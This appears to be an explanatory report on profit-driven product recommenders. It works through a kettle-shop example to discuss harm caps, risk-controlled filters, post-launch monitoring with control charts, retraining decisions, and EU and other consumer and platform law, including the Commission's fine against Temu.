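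The opposing view is that the link fails when customers have no better alternative, or discover the harm too late to blame the recommendation. Jannach and Adomavicius describe a field study by Panniello and colleagues in which profit-maximising email recommendations did not immediately reduce trust. According to *Beyond Personalization* (2019), that study and another found that profit-sensitive recommendations raised revenue without significantly reducing satisfaction. These results are consistent with both views, since satisfied customers may have lost nothing or may not have known what they lost.

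In the kettle example, the disagreement depends on how much future profit the shop loses when a kettle fails. Even if the shop refunds every failure entirely at its own expense, B earns more than A unless each failure also loses the shop about 28 in future profit, which is what it earns on three to seven kettles. If only one in four disappointed buyers leaves, each lost customer has to be worth about 110 in future profit. A grocer could easily lose that much when a weekly customer leaves, but a shop that sells someone a kettle every few years probably would not, especially if the buyer blames the manufacturer.

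Relying on long-run profit to protect consumers makes the most sense for goods that people buy often and can judge quickly. Where long-run profit does protect them, a cap on estimated harm should rarely change the ranking, and the main expense would be measuring the harm. The stronger objection to a cap is that harm estimates can be wrong, in which case it could hide good products and leave buyers worse off.

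### Limits with a statistical guarantee

De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, designed a filter that keeps the average share of unwanted recommendations below a chosen limit, α. The system gives every item a risk score, removes those above a cutoff and ranks the rest. To set the cutoff, the operator uses records from n users that it kept out of training. For each possible cutoff, it calculates the average share of recommendations that those users flagged as unwanted, then chooses the most lenient cutoff that satisfies

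n/(n + 1) × average share + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

The second term allows for the next user having the worst possible experience. With a limit of 5%, the average share in the records can be at most 4.9% if there are 999 users and 3.1% if there are 49.

If new users are statistically similar to the recorded ones, the expected share of unwanted items is then at most α, however poor the risk scores are. Less accurate scores mean the filter has to remove more items. The guarantee covers only items that users flag, and only on average, so one person in ten could find half of their recommendations unwanted while everyone else found none.

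De Toni and colleagues tested the method on data from Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. It met or exceeded its targets, but removing videos shortened the lists and reduced ranking quality. Refilling the lists with videos that users had already seen and not flagged preserved more of that quality. However, users flagged some of those videos the second time, which broke the guarantee until the researchers excluded videos that users had skipped the first time. The method also applied one cutoff to everyone, so the few people who flagged many videos made the filter stricter for the rest.

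For the kettle shop, "flagged" could mean "broke within a year". The records would then be at least a year old, and the kettles now on sale might differ from the ones recorded. Using early returns instead would provide data sooner but miss most breakdowns.

Users can also misuse the filter to worsen other people's recommendations. In *With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni and colleagues, 2026), a simulated group of 1% of users coordinated to flag videos and reduced ranking quality for everyone else by up to 20%. The guarantee still held because the false flags made the filter stricter than necessary. In the worst case, where the group knew the platform's hidden risk scores, up to 80% of recommendations were videos people had already seen. Less informed groups generally did less damage.

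The group could not single out one category of videos, but the researchers kept the risk scores fixed. If a shop updates its failure estimates from complaints, it loses that protection, and a rival could target kettle A by filing complaints about it. Accepting only complaints linked to a purchase would make this more expensive. The researchers also propose a separate limit for each user, which greatly reduced the damage in their tests. This requires a lot of data on each person, and most people buy too few kettles to provide it.

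### Meeting the limit without reducing harm

A platform can meet a limit on measured harm while its true harm exceeds that limit. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, study a platform that can present the same harmful content in several versions, some of which score lower on the auditor's measure. In one example with invented scores, the platform met a limit of 0.20 while its true harm was 0.472. When the auditor gave each version the highest score of any version of the same content, true harm fell to 0.172.

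A shop could do something similar by relisting kettle B under a new product code with no record of failures. The auditor should link listings of the same product and apply one failure rate to all of them. Calculating that rate from their pooled sales would be better than using the highest rate of any one listing, which might be based on only two sales.

Harm can also move to an outcome the limit does not cover. Suppose the shop excludes kettles that fail more than 5% of the time, and also stocks kettle C, which costs 60, earns the shop 15 per sale, fails 2% of the time and sells on 6% of displays. C passes the limit and earns 0.90 per display, so it ranks first. Its average cost to the buyer is 61.20, which is 20 more than A's. Unless C is better in other ways, the limit has replaced a loss of 7.85 with a loss of 20. A penalty that counts both price and failures would avoid this. With a weight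 of 0.6, A ranks first with a score of 0.40, followed by B at about 0.34 and C at 0.18.

### Who bears the harm and who sets the limit

A cap on average harm leaves the operator free to decide who bears it. The kettle shop can meet its cap of 0.314 by showing B first to half its visitors, and it would earn most by choosing people who rarely compare prices. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025) recommends asking whether a better average comes with much worse results for some users. A stricter rule applies the cap to every group:

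average harm per display in each group ≤ H

Setting a separate limit for each customer group prevents the shop from concentrating the harm on older or poorer customers, provided that the auditor has named those groups in advance and the shop knows who belongs to them. Estimates for small groups are also unreliable. With 100 buyers and a 9% failure rate, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way. An auditor could use group limits where the groups are large enough and exclude dangerous products for everyone, since a low average rate of harm doesn't make it acceptable to recommend a kettle that catches fire.

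The team that earns money from the ranking is badly placed to choose H or λ, as the allegations about Amazon's rejected guardrails illustrate. De Toni and colleagues let users choose their own limit, which suits matters of taste but works less well for hidden failure rates, given that many participants in Schleef's lottery experiment paid to get the worse algorithm. A regulator or an independent unit inside the company has less of a conflict of interest, but Burnat and Davidson warn that platforms may lobby over the threshold and what counts as equivalent. They suggest publishing results under both the official rules and a stricter version.

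Whoever sets the cap should see how it affects both the seller's margin and buyers' losses. For the kettle shop, reducing the cap from 0.314 to zero would lower margin by 0.16 per display and spare buyers an average loss of 0.314.

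## Monitoring thresholds and when to retrain

A harm limit in the ranking score relies on estimates, which can go out of date. Suppose the maker of kettle A switches to a cheaper heating element and the failure rate rises from 3% to 12%. The shop's score still uses 3%, so its estimate of harm stays the same while more buyers get broken kettles. This is drift, a change over time in the data, or in how inputs relate to outcomes, that makes a model behave differently than it did in testing. The shop has to keep measuring what happens to buyers to catch drift and any harm that the launch tests missed.

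### What to measure after launch

| Measure | How to calculate it | When it is available | A harmless reason for a rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overpayment | Price paid minus the cheapest equivalent offer at that moment, as an average and as the share of purchases with a gap above 10% | Same day | Buyers pay extra for faster delivery |
| High-margin share | Share of the top three places that go to the most profitable quarter of products in a category | Same day | A popular new product happens to earn more |
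| Complaints | Complaints per 1,000 purchases | Days to weeks | The shop makes complaining easier |
| Returns | Returns per 100 purchases from the same week | Two to six weeks | The shop sells more clothes, which often don't fit |
| Failures | Breakdowns and warranty claims per 100 units, by months since purchase | Six months to two years | The shop extends its warranty |

The same-day measures are early indicators. A rise in the high-margin share shows that the ranking has changed, but buyers may be no worse off. Failures are much better evidence of harm, but they appear only after the shop has sold thousands more of the product.

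A shop can partly fill the gap by predicting failures from what it currently recommends. Suppose it ranks kettle A first for 90% of visitors and kettle B first for 10%, and each visitor buys the first kettle or nothing. With the usual purchase and failure rates, about 3.5% of the kettles sold will fail. If a new ranking puts B first for 60% of visitors, the predicted rate rises to 6.3% on the day of the change. The prediction depends on accurate failure rates, so the shop still has to check it against real breakdowns.

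The shop needs to match each return to the week the item was bought. If it instead divides this week's returns by this week's sales, a successful promotion will make the return rate appear to fall, because the new buyers have not had time to send anything back.

### From a baseline to an alarm

Suppose buyers usually return 4% of the products they buy through recommendations, and the shop sells 10,000 of these products a week. Chance moves the weekly rate up and down even when nothing has changed. The standard error, which measures the typical size of these random movements, is

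√(0.04 × 0.96 / 10,000) = 0.196 percentage points

A common rule in factory quality control is to raise an alarm when a figure is more than three standard errors from its baseline. Here the upper limit is about 4.59%, and the rate would exceed it by chance less than once a decade.

This rule is good at catching large jumps. If the return rate rose to 5%, the first week's figure would have about a 97% chance of crossing the limit. But if the rate rose to only 4.2%, each week's figure would have about a 2.7% chance of crossing it, and the alarm would take about 38 weeks on average to go off. By then, buyers would have returned about 760 more products than usual.

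The limit also depends on how much the shop sells. It would be 6.9% for a category with 400 purchases a week and 4.06% for one with a million. Because these limits don't reflect a decision about how much harm is acceptable, the shop should separately set a tolerated increase, such as 0.3 percentage points above the baseline, and then check whether it has enough data to detect a breach in a reasonable time.

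Return rates vary with the season and the mix of products as well as by chance, so a threshold that allows only for chance will produce too many false alarms. If the standard deviation of the weekly rate is 0.3 percentage points instead of 0.196, the 4.59% limit will produce a false alarm about every 40 weeks. Comparing buyers with a small, randomly chosen group who still see the old ranking removes most of this problem, because the season affects both groups.

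The other mistake is to keep updating the baseline from recent data. The return rate could then rise from 4% to 6% over several years without triggering an alarm, because each small increase also raises the baseline. The original baseline should stay in place until someone outside the ranking team approves a change and records the reason.

### Adding up small increases

A cumulative-sum chart reacts faster to small, lasting changes because it combines evidence from many weeks. The shop in the example expects 400 returns a week and wants to detect a rise of about 20. It keeps a running total of returns beyond 410, the midpoint between the old level and the one it wants to detect:

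new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + this week's returns − 410)

The alarm sounds when the total exceeds 98, which is five standard errors measured in returns. At the old rate, the total tends to fall by 10 a week, so it stays near zero. At 4.2%, it tends to rise by 10 a week, and the alarm sounds after about ten weeks on average. That is 28 weeks sooner than with the single-week limit, and after about 200 extra returns instead of 760. If weekly variation is purely random, false alarms are also slightly rarer, at about one every 18 years instead of every 14.

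The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the average time to an alarm for changes of different sizes. Here are its figures, with the return rates from the example added.

| Rise in the return rate | Single-week limit | Cumulative sum | Cumulative sum with head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 weeks | 465 weeks | 430 weeks |
| Half a standard error, to 4.1% | 155 | 38 | 29 |
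| One standard error, to 4.2% | 44 | 10 | 6 |
| Two standard errors, to 4.4% | 6.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Three standard errors, to 4.6% | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

These charts also raise an alarm when the rate falls, which roughly doubles the number of false alarms. The single-week figure is 44 weeks instead of 38 because 4.2% is slightly more than one standard error above 4%, and because a higher return rate varies slightly more. It makes sense to use both charts together, since the single-week limit detects big jumps faster.

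Separate charts for vulnerable groups can reveal harm that barely changes the overall rate. Suppose older customers make 5% of purchases, and their return rate rises from 4% to 6%. The overall rate rises only to 4.1%, which a cumulative-sum chart would take about 38 weeks to detect. A chart for older customers alone would detect the rise in about four weeks. More charts also produce more false alarms. If each of 50 charts produces one every 18 years, together they produce nearly three a year. The shop can reduce that number by charting only the groups and measures that matter most, or by requiring stronger evidence before each chart raises an alarm.

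### Weighing false alarms against delay

The software company SAS describes three ways to choose the settings of a cumulative-sum chart, based on the average time to an alarm, the probability of error, or cost. Cost is the most useful basis for a shop that can put rough prices on its mistakes.

If the shop lowers the alarm total from 98 to 78, it will detect a rise to 4.2% about two weeks sooner, but false alarms will come every six or seven years instead of every 18. If each extra return costs the buyer and the shop 10 between them, detecting the rise two weeks sooner saves 400. If investigating a false alarm costs 3,000, the additional false alarms cost about 300 a year. The lower total is worthwhile if rises of this size happen more than about three times in four years.

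If a charger may catch fire, a single confirmed report should be enough for the shop to suspend sales while it investigates, without waiting for a trend.

### Tests that allow continuous checking

An ordinary significance test is designed for one look at the data. If an analyst tests each week's returns separately at the 5% level, there is a 93% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. A cumulative-sum chart makes false alarms rare, but it will eventually produce one. "Anytime-valid" tests limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how often someone checks.

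*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses an approach called testing by betting. For the shop, the analyst could start with one unit of imaginary money and bet that the return rate is above a limit of 4.3%. Each returned product multiplies the money by 0.045/0.043, or about 1.047, and each product that the buyer keeps multiplies it by 0.955/0.957, or about 0.998. If the true rate is exactly 4.3%, the bets break even on average, and at lower rates they lose money, so in either case the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most one in 20. The analyst can therefore check after every purchase and raise the alarm at 20 units. If the true rate is 4.5%, the alarm comes after about six weeks on average.

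Another approach places statistical bounds around the measured rates. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, raise an alarm when

lower bound on the average error rate since launch > upper bound on the baseline rate + tolerated increase

The bounds allow for sampling error, and the one on the left remains valid through repeated checks. The method is designed for cases where the monitor knows only a few true outcomes. It fills in the rest with predictions, then uses the known outcomes to correct them. In its simplest form, the estimate is

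predicted rate where the outcome is unknown + (actual rate − predicted rate) where it is known

Suppose a model predicts that 5% of this year's kettles have failed. The shop phones 500 randomly chosen buyers, for whom the model also predicted 5%, and finds that 6% of their kettles failed. The corrected estimate for all buyers is therefore 6%. The sample has to be random because people who complain are much more likely than others to have a broken kettle.

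Zhang and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier by gradually adding noise to the pictures. The average error rate crossed the permitted level at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, while a method using only known outcomes raised one at about step 800 and a method using only predictions raised none during the test. In a similar test with a language model, the delay fell from about 250 steps to 220. These gains are modest, and the tests allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm. None of the experiments involved a recommender. The method also needs some true outcomes from each period, so it can reduce the number of buyers the shop has to phone but cannot detect twelve-month failures after one month.

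Averaging everything since launch can also make a monitor slow to react. Suppose the limit is 4.3%, and returns stay at 4% for a year and then jump to 5%. Even with perfect data, the average since launch would take 23 weeks to cross the limit. A cumulative-sum chart, or an average over recent weeks only, would react much sooner.

### How much harm to tolerate

No regulator or technical standard appears to set a numerical level of returns, overpayment or product failures at which a company must retrain or change its recommender. In the US National Institute of Standards and Technology report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops and a review of 87 papers, and concluded that best practices and validated methods were still at an early stage. How often to monitor also remains an open question. The report concentrates on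 generative AI, so it is indirect evidence about shops' recommenders.

Hilbert, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *8%–10% of algorithmic recommendations are 'bad', but…*, compare the risk from recommenders with the risk from food. They combined 151 audits from 33 studies and classed roughly 8% to 10% of recommendations as "bad", meaning potentially harmful. The US Food and Drug Administration publishes the levels of natural defects, such as mould and insect infestation, that it accepts in food. The median level across 89 products was 7%. US standards also allowed salmonella in up to 7.5% of chicken carcass and ground beef samples. Hilbert and colleagues argue that recommenders carry a similar level of risk and so should also have a public regulator.

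The similarity between the rates of bad recommendations and food defects depends partly on which average Hilbert and colleagues use. The mean share of bad recommendations was 10.1%, or 8.9% without three extreme results, but the median was 5.9%, which is below the median for food defects. Many of the audits deliberately searched for risky material, which probably raised the figures. The food agency also says the defects it accepts pose no health hazard, whereas Hilbert and colleagues counted recommendations that might do harm.

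For a shop, the bigger problem is that the audits covered misinformation, political extremism, harm to children, discrimination and mental health. Only two concerned Amazon, and both were about vaccine misinformation. The comparison therefore gives no reason to think a 7% rate of failures or overpayment is acceptable.

Food rules are a useful example of how to set limits. They allowed salmonella in 7.5% of chicken carcass samples and 1.7% of young turkey samples, but allowed no listeria in ready-to-eat food. Inspectors put plants in a better category if their salmonella rate was no more than half the limit. A shop could likewise allow no known dangerous products, a small increase in breakdowns and a larger increase in returns for poor fit, with an early warning halfway to each of the last two limits.

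The shop's current return rate may already be too high. If 4% of recommended products are returned, but a test of another ranking achieves 3% with equally useful recommendations, the shop should measure the tolerated increase from 3%. Hilbert and colleagues found no correlation between the shares of good and bad recommendations in the 50 audits that measured both. This suggests that reducing harm need not make recommendations less useful, though the audits covered very different systems.

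### When retraining is worth its cost

Retraining helps when the model's predictions have become wrong and newer data can correct them. If shoppers start to prefer quieter kettles, for example, a model trained on last year's purchases will underestimate how often people buy them.

A drift alarm alone does not show that retraining is worthwhile. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn et al., 2025) presents a method that adds the cost of retraining to the cost of the model's errors over a fixed period. The method forecasts the accuracy of the current model and a retrained one, accounts for uncertainty in those forecasts, and retrains if that is likely to lower the total cost.

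Drift detectors signal a need for retraining whenever the data change enough. In one test comparing them with another approach, models predicted whether electricity prices would rise or fall.

| | Retrainings when costly | Total cost | Retrainings when cheap | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift detector | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
| Cost-aware method | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| Best possible schedule | 0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

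The detector took no account of the cost of retraining, so it retrained equally often whether that cost was high or low, which was too often when it was high and too seldom when it was low. The new method had the lowest total cost on six of seven data sets. An older cost-aware method did slightly better on the seventh, which concerned flight delays. Regol and colleagues did not test a recommender.

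Whether retraining is worthwhile depends on whose costs the shop counts. Suppose retraining costs 5,000, and drift causes 20 extra returns a week, each costing the buyer and the shop a combined 10. Retraining pays for itself if it prevents those returns for at least 25 weeks. If the shop counts only its own share, say 4 per return, retraining has to prevent them for more than 62 weeks, so a shop that leaves out buyers' losses will retrain too late.

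Retraining cannot correct a harmful objective. If the shop ranks by margin, kettle B stays first even with perfect purchase estimates.

### Learning from choices the old ranking produced

Retraining can preserve the old ranking even after the shop changes the objective, for example from margin to expected sales revenue. In the earlier experiment, 10% of visitors bought kettle A and 6% bought B when A was first, while 8% bought each kettle when B was first. The old ranking always put B first, so its logs show only the 8% rates. From these, a model that ignores position would calculate revenue per display as 3.20 for A and 3.60 for B, and B would stay first. If the shop had measured each kettle in first place, the figures would have been 4.00 for A and 3.60 for B.

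Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, simulated two years of monthly retraining with eight recommenders. They used the purchase histories of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 Last.fm users. The simulated users chose some items from a list of 20 recommendations and others on their own, and the researchers varied the share chosen from the list.

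In the Amazon simulations, following recommendations more often generally concentrated purchases on popular items. The researchers measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items sell equally and approaches 1 when a few items account for almost all sales. For one recommender, the coefficient rose from 0.71 when users ignored the recommendations to 0.95 when they always followed them. The effect was much weaker on Last.fm and varied by algorithm. One algorithm, which recommended items similar to a person's past choices, sent more purchases to less popular products.

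Each person's choices also became less varied over the two years, although *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) had reported that the feedback loop broadens what individuals buy. Comparing only the final results would miss this decline, because people who followed recommendations more often sometimes ended up with more varied histories than those who followed them less. An auditor should therefore track the same measures month by month.

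But the recommender may not have caused most of that narrowing. Variety fell similarly no matter how often people followed recommendations. When the simulated users chose on their own, 40% of their options came from their past purchases and another 40% from generally popular items, which would narrow their choices anyway. The rise in concentration is better evidence of a feedback loop, because in the Amazon data it changed with how much people used recommendations.

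Real platforms do not always follow this pattern. Fletcher and colleagues cite a field experiment at Spotify in which recommendations made each listener's podcasts less varied but increased variety across all listeners. Barlacchi and colleagues also did not measure prices or failures, so their results do not show whether buyers lost money.

A shop can weaken the feedback loop by showing safe, relevant products in random order to a small share of visitors and using the results to correct for the effect of position on their choices. It should also keep some of this data out of training and use it to test new models. Otherwise, a new model may appear accurate only because it predicts the choices that the old ranking encouraged.

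### Matching the remedy to the cause

| What the investigation finds | Remedy | Check before closing the case |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions no longer match recent purchases or returns | Retrain on newer data | Predictions match outcomes in data kept out of training |
| Predictions are accurate, but higher earnings put worse products first | Change the objective or add a harm limit | Rerun past searches and compare buyers' expected losses |
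| The training data reflect the old ranking | Collect data from randomised positions, then retrain | The new model predicts purchases at randomised positions |
| One product or batch is unsafe or fails unusually often | Remove it, including duplicate listings | It no longer appears in search, recommendations or advertisements |
| The harm began with a new release | Roll back to the previous version | The measure returns to its earlier level |
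| Buyers have already lost money | Compensate them, alongside any other remedy | Payments reach those affected, including people who never complained |

Several rows can apply at once. When a release causes serious harm, the shop should usually roll it back before investigating, since finding the cause may take weeks. Rolling back will not help if the cause is a supplier's faulty batch. It may also restore an older problem, so the shop needs to know how the previous version performed on the same measures.

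Changing the system does not repay past buyers. If 1,000 people bought kettle B instead of A and gained nothing else from it, their expected losses total 7,850. The shop could refund the price difference to all of them and the rest of the purchase price to those whose kettles fail.

Before launch, the shop should write down each threshold, the first response if it is crossed, the deadline for that response and the person responsible. Otherwise, the team that earns money from the ranking can dispute the threshold after it has been crossed. An auditor should also check that a measure improved because buyers were better off, since a company can sometimes meet a target without reducing harm.

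To find out quickly whether a remedy worked, the shop can restart the cumulative-sum chart at half the alarm total, 49 in the example, instead of zero. If returns are still at 4.2%, this head start cuts the average time to another alarm from about ten weeks to six. The shop also has to wait for the return period to end, so the answer would normally take two to three months.

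## Audits and penalties under consumer and platform law

A shop can drop harm thresholds it sets for itself, but the law makes some auditing for harm compulsory, most extensively in the European Union. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to assess the risks their recommenders create and pay for a yearly outside audit. In May 2026, the European Commission, which enforces these duties, fined the marketplace Temu €200 million for assessing its risks badly.

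### What the Digital Services Act requires

The first duty in the table applies to all but the smallest online platforms. The rest apply only to platforms that the Commission has designated as "very large", which means that at least 45 million people in the EU use them each month.

| Duty | What the platform must do | Use to an auditor looking for steering |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking disclosure (Article 27) | State the main parameters of its recommenders and why some matter more than others | A list of factors, usually without their weights |
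| Risk assessment (Article 34) | Examine at least once a year how its design, including its recommenders, contributes to systemic risks | The company's own evidence of harm |
| Mitigation (Article 35) | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, which can include changing a recommender | Grounds for demanding a different objective |
| Independent audit (Article 37) | Pay an outside organisation to check its compliance at least once a year | An opinion on each duty |
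| Option without profiling (Article 38) | Offer a version of each recommender that does not use personal profiles | A second ranking to compare with the first |
| Data access (Article 40) | Give researchers public data and, for approved studies of systemic risks, internal data | Possibly display logs and return rates |

These duties leave gaps. The DSA covers businesses that host other people's offers, so a shop that sells only its own products is not an online platform under the Act, even if its ranking harms buyers. A marketplace that used the same ranking would be covered.

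Selling an overpriced but safe kettle is legal, so it does not fall under Article 34's risk of spreading illegal products. But the article also lists harm to "a high level of consumer protection", and systematically steering consumers towards overpriced products could arguably count as that. The Temu decision does not settle this because it concerned illegal products.

The option without profiling also gives buyers limited protection, because a marketplace can still rank products by profit without using personal data. It could multiply each kettle's average purchase rate by its own earnings on that kettle and show everyone the same order, with kettle B first. Amazon challenged the duty to offer this option, along with its designation as a very large platform, and the EU's General Court dismissed the case in November 2025.

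Access to internal data could help auditors most, because outside tests cannot reveal margins or failures. Approved researchers have been able to request such data since October 2025. The European Commission has also enforced the duty to share data. In July 2026 it accepted X's plan to meet its obligations on transparency and researchers' access, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026).

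### Paid positions under EU consumer law

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive also covers smaller companies. Since 2022, it has banned search results that hide advertising or payments for a higher position. A seller's agreement to pay extra commission for a better position counts as payment. Marketplaces and comparison sites must explain the main parameters behind their rankings, and the relative importance of each, on a page that people can easily reach from the results.

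The ban treats two similar kettle cases differently. If kettle B's maker raises its commission from 10% to 12% to reach the top, the marketplace has to disclose the payment. If a shop puts B first because its own margin is 9 instead of 4, nobody has paid for the position, so the ban does not apply, even though the buyer's expected loss is 7.85 in both cases. Calling B "our best kettle" could still break the general rules against misleading people.

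A 2019 regulation requires platforms to give similar information to the businesses that sell through them, including how payments can affect their rank. In November 2025, the Commission proposed repealing it as part of a simplification of digital law.

### Britain, the United States and China

In April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced the 2008 regulations that had been Britain's main law on unfair trading. The Competition and Markets Authority can now fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court first. The Act bans misleading omissions, which can include hiding the effect of payments on a ranking. After the authority took action on this issue under the old regulations, six hotel-booking sites, including Booking.com, Expedia and Trivago, committed in 2019 to telling people when commissions affected the order of results.

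The United States has no equivalent of the EU's general duty to disclose ranking parameters, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive or unfair practices. In 2020, the loan-comparison site LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000 to settle FTC charges that it sold higher positions in rankings it described as objective. That case, like the Australian one against Trivago, depended on what the site told consumers. A shop that ranks by profit margin and makes no claims about its ranking would be harder for the FTC to act against. The INFORM Consumers Act, in force since 2023, requires marketplaces to verify high-volume sellers but does not regulate ranking.

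China has more specific rules. Its E-Commerce Law, in force since 2019, requires marketplaces to let shoppers sort results in several ways, such as by price, sales or the seller's credit rating. Sorting by price can help buyers who use it, but it leaves the default order unchanged. Marketplaces must also label products ranked by bidding as advertisements, and a company that tailors results to a person must also offer results that ignore personal characteristics. Rules on recommendation algorithms that followed in March 2022 require companies to publish the basic principles of their algorithms, let people switch off personalised recommendations and review their models regularly. They also forbid models that induce excessive spending and ban unreasonable price differences based on a customer's habits.

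### Why the Commission fined Temu

The European Commission opened proceedings against Temu on 31 October 2024. In July 2025, it preliminarily found that Temu had not properly assessed the risk of illegal products (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2025). It issued its final decision on 28 May 2026. Temu's 2024 risk assessment had three main faults, according to the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026).

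- It relied on general information about e-commerce instead of evidence about Temu itself, such as public reports and product tests.
- It seriously underestimated how often people in the EU were likely to come across illegal products. In a mystery-shopping exercise for the Commission, a very high percentage of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests. A high percentage of the baby toys posed medium or high risks, because they contained too much of a restricted chemical or had parts that could come off and suffocate a child.
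- It did not properly assess how the service's design could spread illegal products further. The design included the recommender systems and a programme in which affiliated influencers promoted products.

The Commission faulted Temu for failing to examine properly whether its recommender made illegal products more prominent. The Commission did not state in its announcement that the recommender had done so, or that dangerous products ranked higher because they earned Temu more.

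A marketplace could examine the question by calculating

amplification = share of displays that go to illegal products / share of listings that are illegal

If 2% of listings are illegal but they get 5% of displays, the ranking shows them two and a half times as often as a random selection would. The cause might be that cheap illegal goods attract clicks, which would count against deliberate steering. The platform would still have to deal with the risk, because the DSA covers the effects of a system's design whatever the motive. To estimate both shares, an auditor would have to test products chosen at random from the listings and from the displays.

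The published evidence does not allow this calculation. The Commission's announcement does not give exact failure rates or explain how the testers selected the products. It adds that data from customs and product-safety authorities also showed high rates of non-compliance in the categories tested. The European consumer organisation BEUC, whose 2024 complaint covered Temu's recommender, reports in *Temu sanctioned for not checking risks* (2026) that 53 of 81 products tested in France, Denmark and Germany contained dangerous substances or materials. Another account reports that 59 of 81 products from Temu and its rival SHEIN failed safety standards. Neither figure is an estimate for a typical Temu product or gives any information about rank.

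Temu's €200 million fine was the second under the DSA and, as of June 2026, the largest, according to Slaughter and May's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million under the DSA* (2026). The first was a €120 million fine for X in December 2025. The legal maximum is 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Temu called its fine disproportionate and said the decision concerned its first assessment and did not reflect its current systems, according to Politis' *EU Fines Temu €200 Million Over Dangerous Products and Failed Safety Checks* (2026).

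### The action plan and its deadline

The decision also required Temu to submit a plan for repairing its risk assessment. The Commission accepted that plan on 26 October 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026), Temu will

- base its risk analysis on its own platform
- use "reliable metrics" to measure whether its safeguards reduce the risk
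- assess the limits of its content moderation
- examine whether its recommenders increase the spread of illegal goods
- look at how sellers use Temu's features to promote potentially illegal listings.

Temu must also produce an interim risk assessment covering the six months to 30 November 2026. The Brussels Times reports that Temu has four months to do this, while EconoTimes' *EU Gives Temu Four Months to Carry Out Digital Services Act Plan* (2026) reports that the four months are for carrying out the whole plan. In both accounts, the period ends in late February 2027.

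The interim assessment can provide a baseline, but it will be weak evidence that the plan works because almost five of the six months it covers came before the Commission accepted the plan. To show an improvement, Temu would have to repeat the measurements over a later period.

The news reports do not name the metrics or give targets for them. *Black Friday Comes With a Price as EU Tightens Scrutiny* (Soares, 2026) reports criticism from the European Board for Digital Services, the group of national regulators that advises the Commission. The criticism suggests that Temu had only partially addressed the problem.

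### Final decisions and open questions

Several proceedings against Temu overlapped in late 2026, and they had reached different stages.

| Subject | Latest step | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing the risk of illegal products | €200 million fine, 28 May 2026 | Final decision |
| Repairing that assessment | Commission accepted the plan, 26 October 2026 | Temu still has to carry it out |
| Reducing the risk of illegal products | Commission's findings, 17 November 2026 | Preliminary |
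| Recommender transparency, addictive design and researchers' access to data | Investigation still open when the Commission issued the fine | No finding as of 28 May 2026 |
| Fake discounts, fake reviews and pressure selling | Temu's commitments, 26 November 2026 | National authorities have accepted them |

The fine concerned Article 34, which requires platforms to assess risks, while the November findings concern Article 35, which requires platforms to reduce them. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* lists ineffective product checks, weak content moderation and ineffective sanctions among the problems. All three affect which products the recommender can rank, but none is a finding about ranking itself. Temu told Soares that it disagreed and would respond. The Commission could impose another fine if it confirms the findings.

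Jahangir (2026) reports in *EU Tests Limits of Platform 'Risk Assessments' with €200 Million Temu Fine* that the May decision left three questions open, including the one closest to this subject, whether Temu properly explains how it recommends products. AliExpress, another marketplace, has made legally binding commitments on the transparency of its recommenders and on researchers' access to public data, according to the European Commission's *Commission makes AliExpress commitments under Digital Services Act binding*. The European Commission (2026) adds, in its reply to a European Parliament resolution, that an independent trustee monitors those commitments. Transparency can reveal that commissions influence a ranking, but it does not limit that influence.

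Temu's November commitments, which fall under consumer law, include separating real discounts from price comparisons, checking reviews before publication, showing taxes and fees before checkout, and refunding customers within 14 days. If Temu breaks these commitments, national authorities can impose fines of 4% or more of its turnover in the countries concerned, according to the European Commission's *Temu commits to complying with EU consumer protection rules* (2026). The main commitments require Temu to explain how it ranks reviews but do not mention how it ranks products. They could still improve product rankings indirectly if fake reviews had been pushing bad products up.

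On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would update EU consumer rules. On the same day, it proposed giving itself stronger powers to investigate and fine companies in large consumer cases.

### What statutory audits have shown

The yearly audits under the DSA can miss steering because the Act does not require the auditor to calculate how much buyers overpaid or how many products broke. For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. An auditor can establish that a marketplace discloses its main parameters and offers a ranking without profiling, but a marketplace that put kettle B first could still receive a positive opinion on both duties. Very large platforms began publishing these audit reports in late 2024, after removing confidential information.

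The evidence in the Temu case came largely from sources other than independent audits. The Commission's announcement lists Temu's own risk assessments, its answers to formal questions, information from third parties, the mystery-shopping exercise, and data from customs and product-safety authorities. It does not mention an independent audit, though the list is not exhaustive. The mystery shopping exposed a problem that Temu's paperwork had understated.

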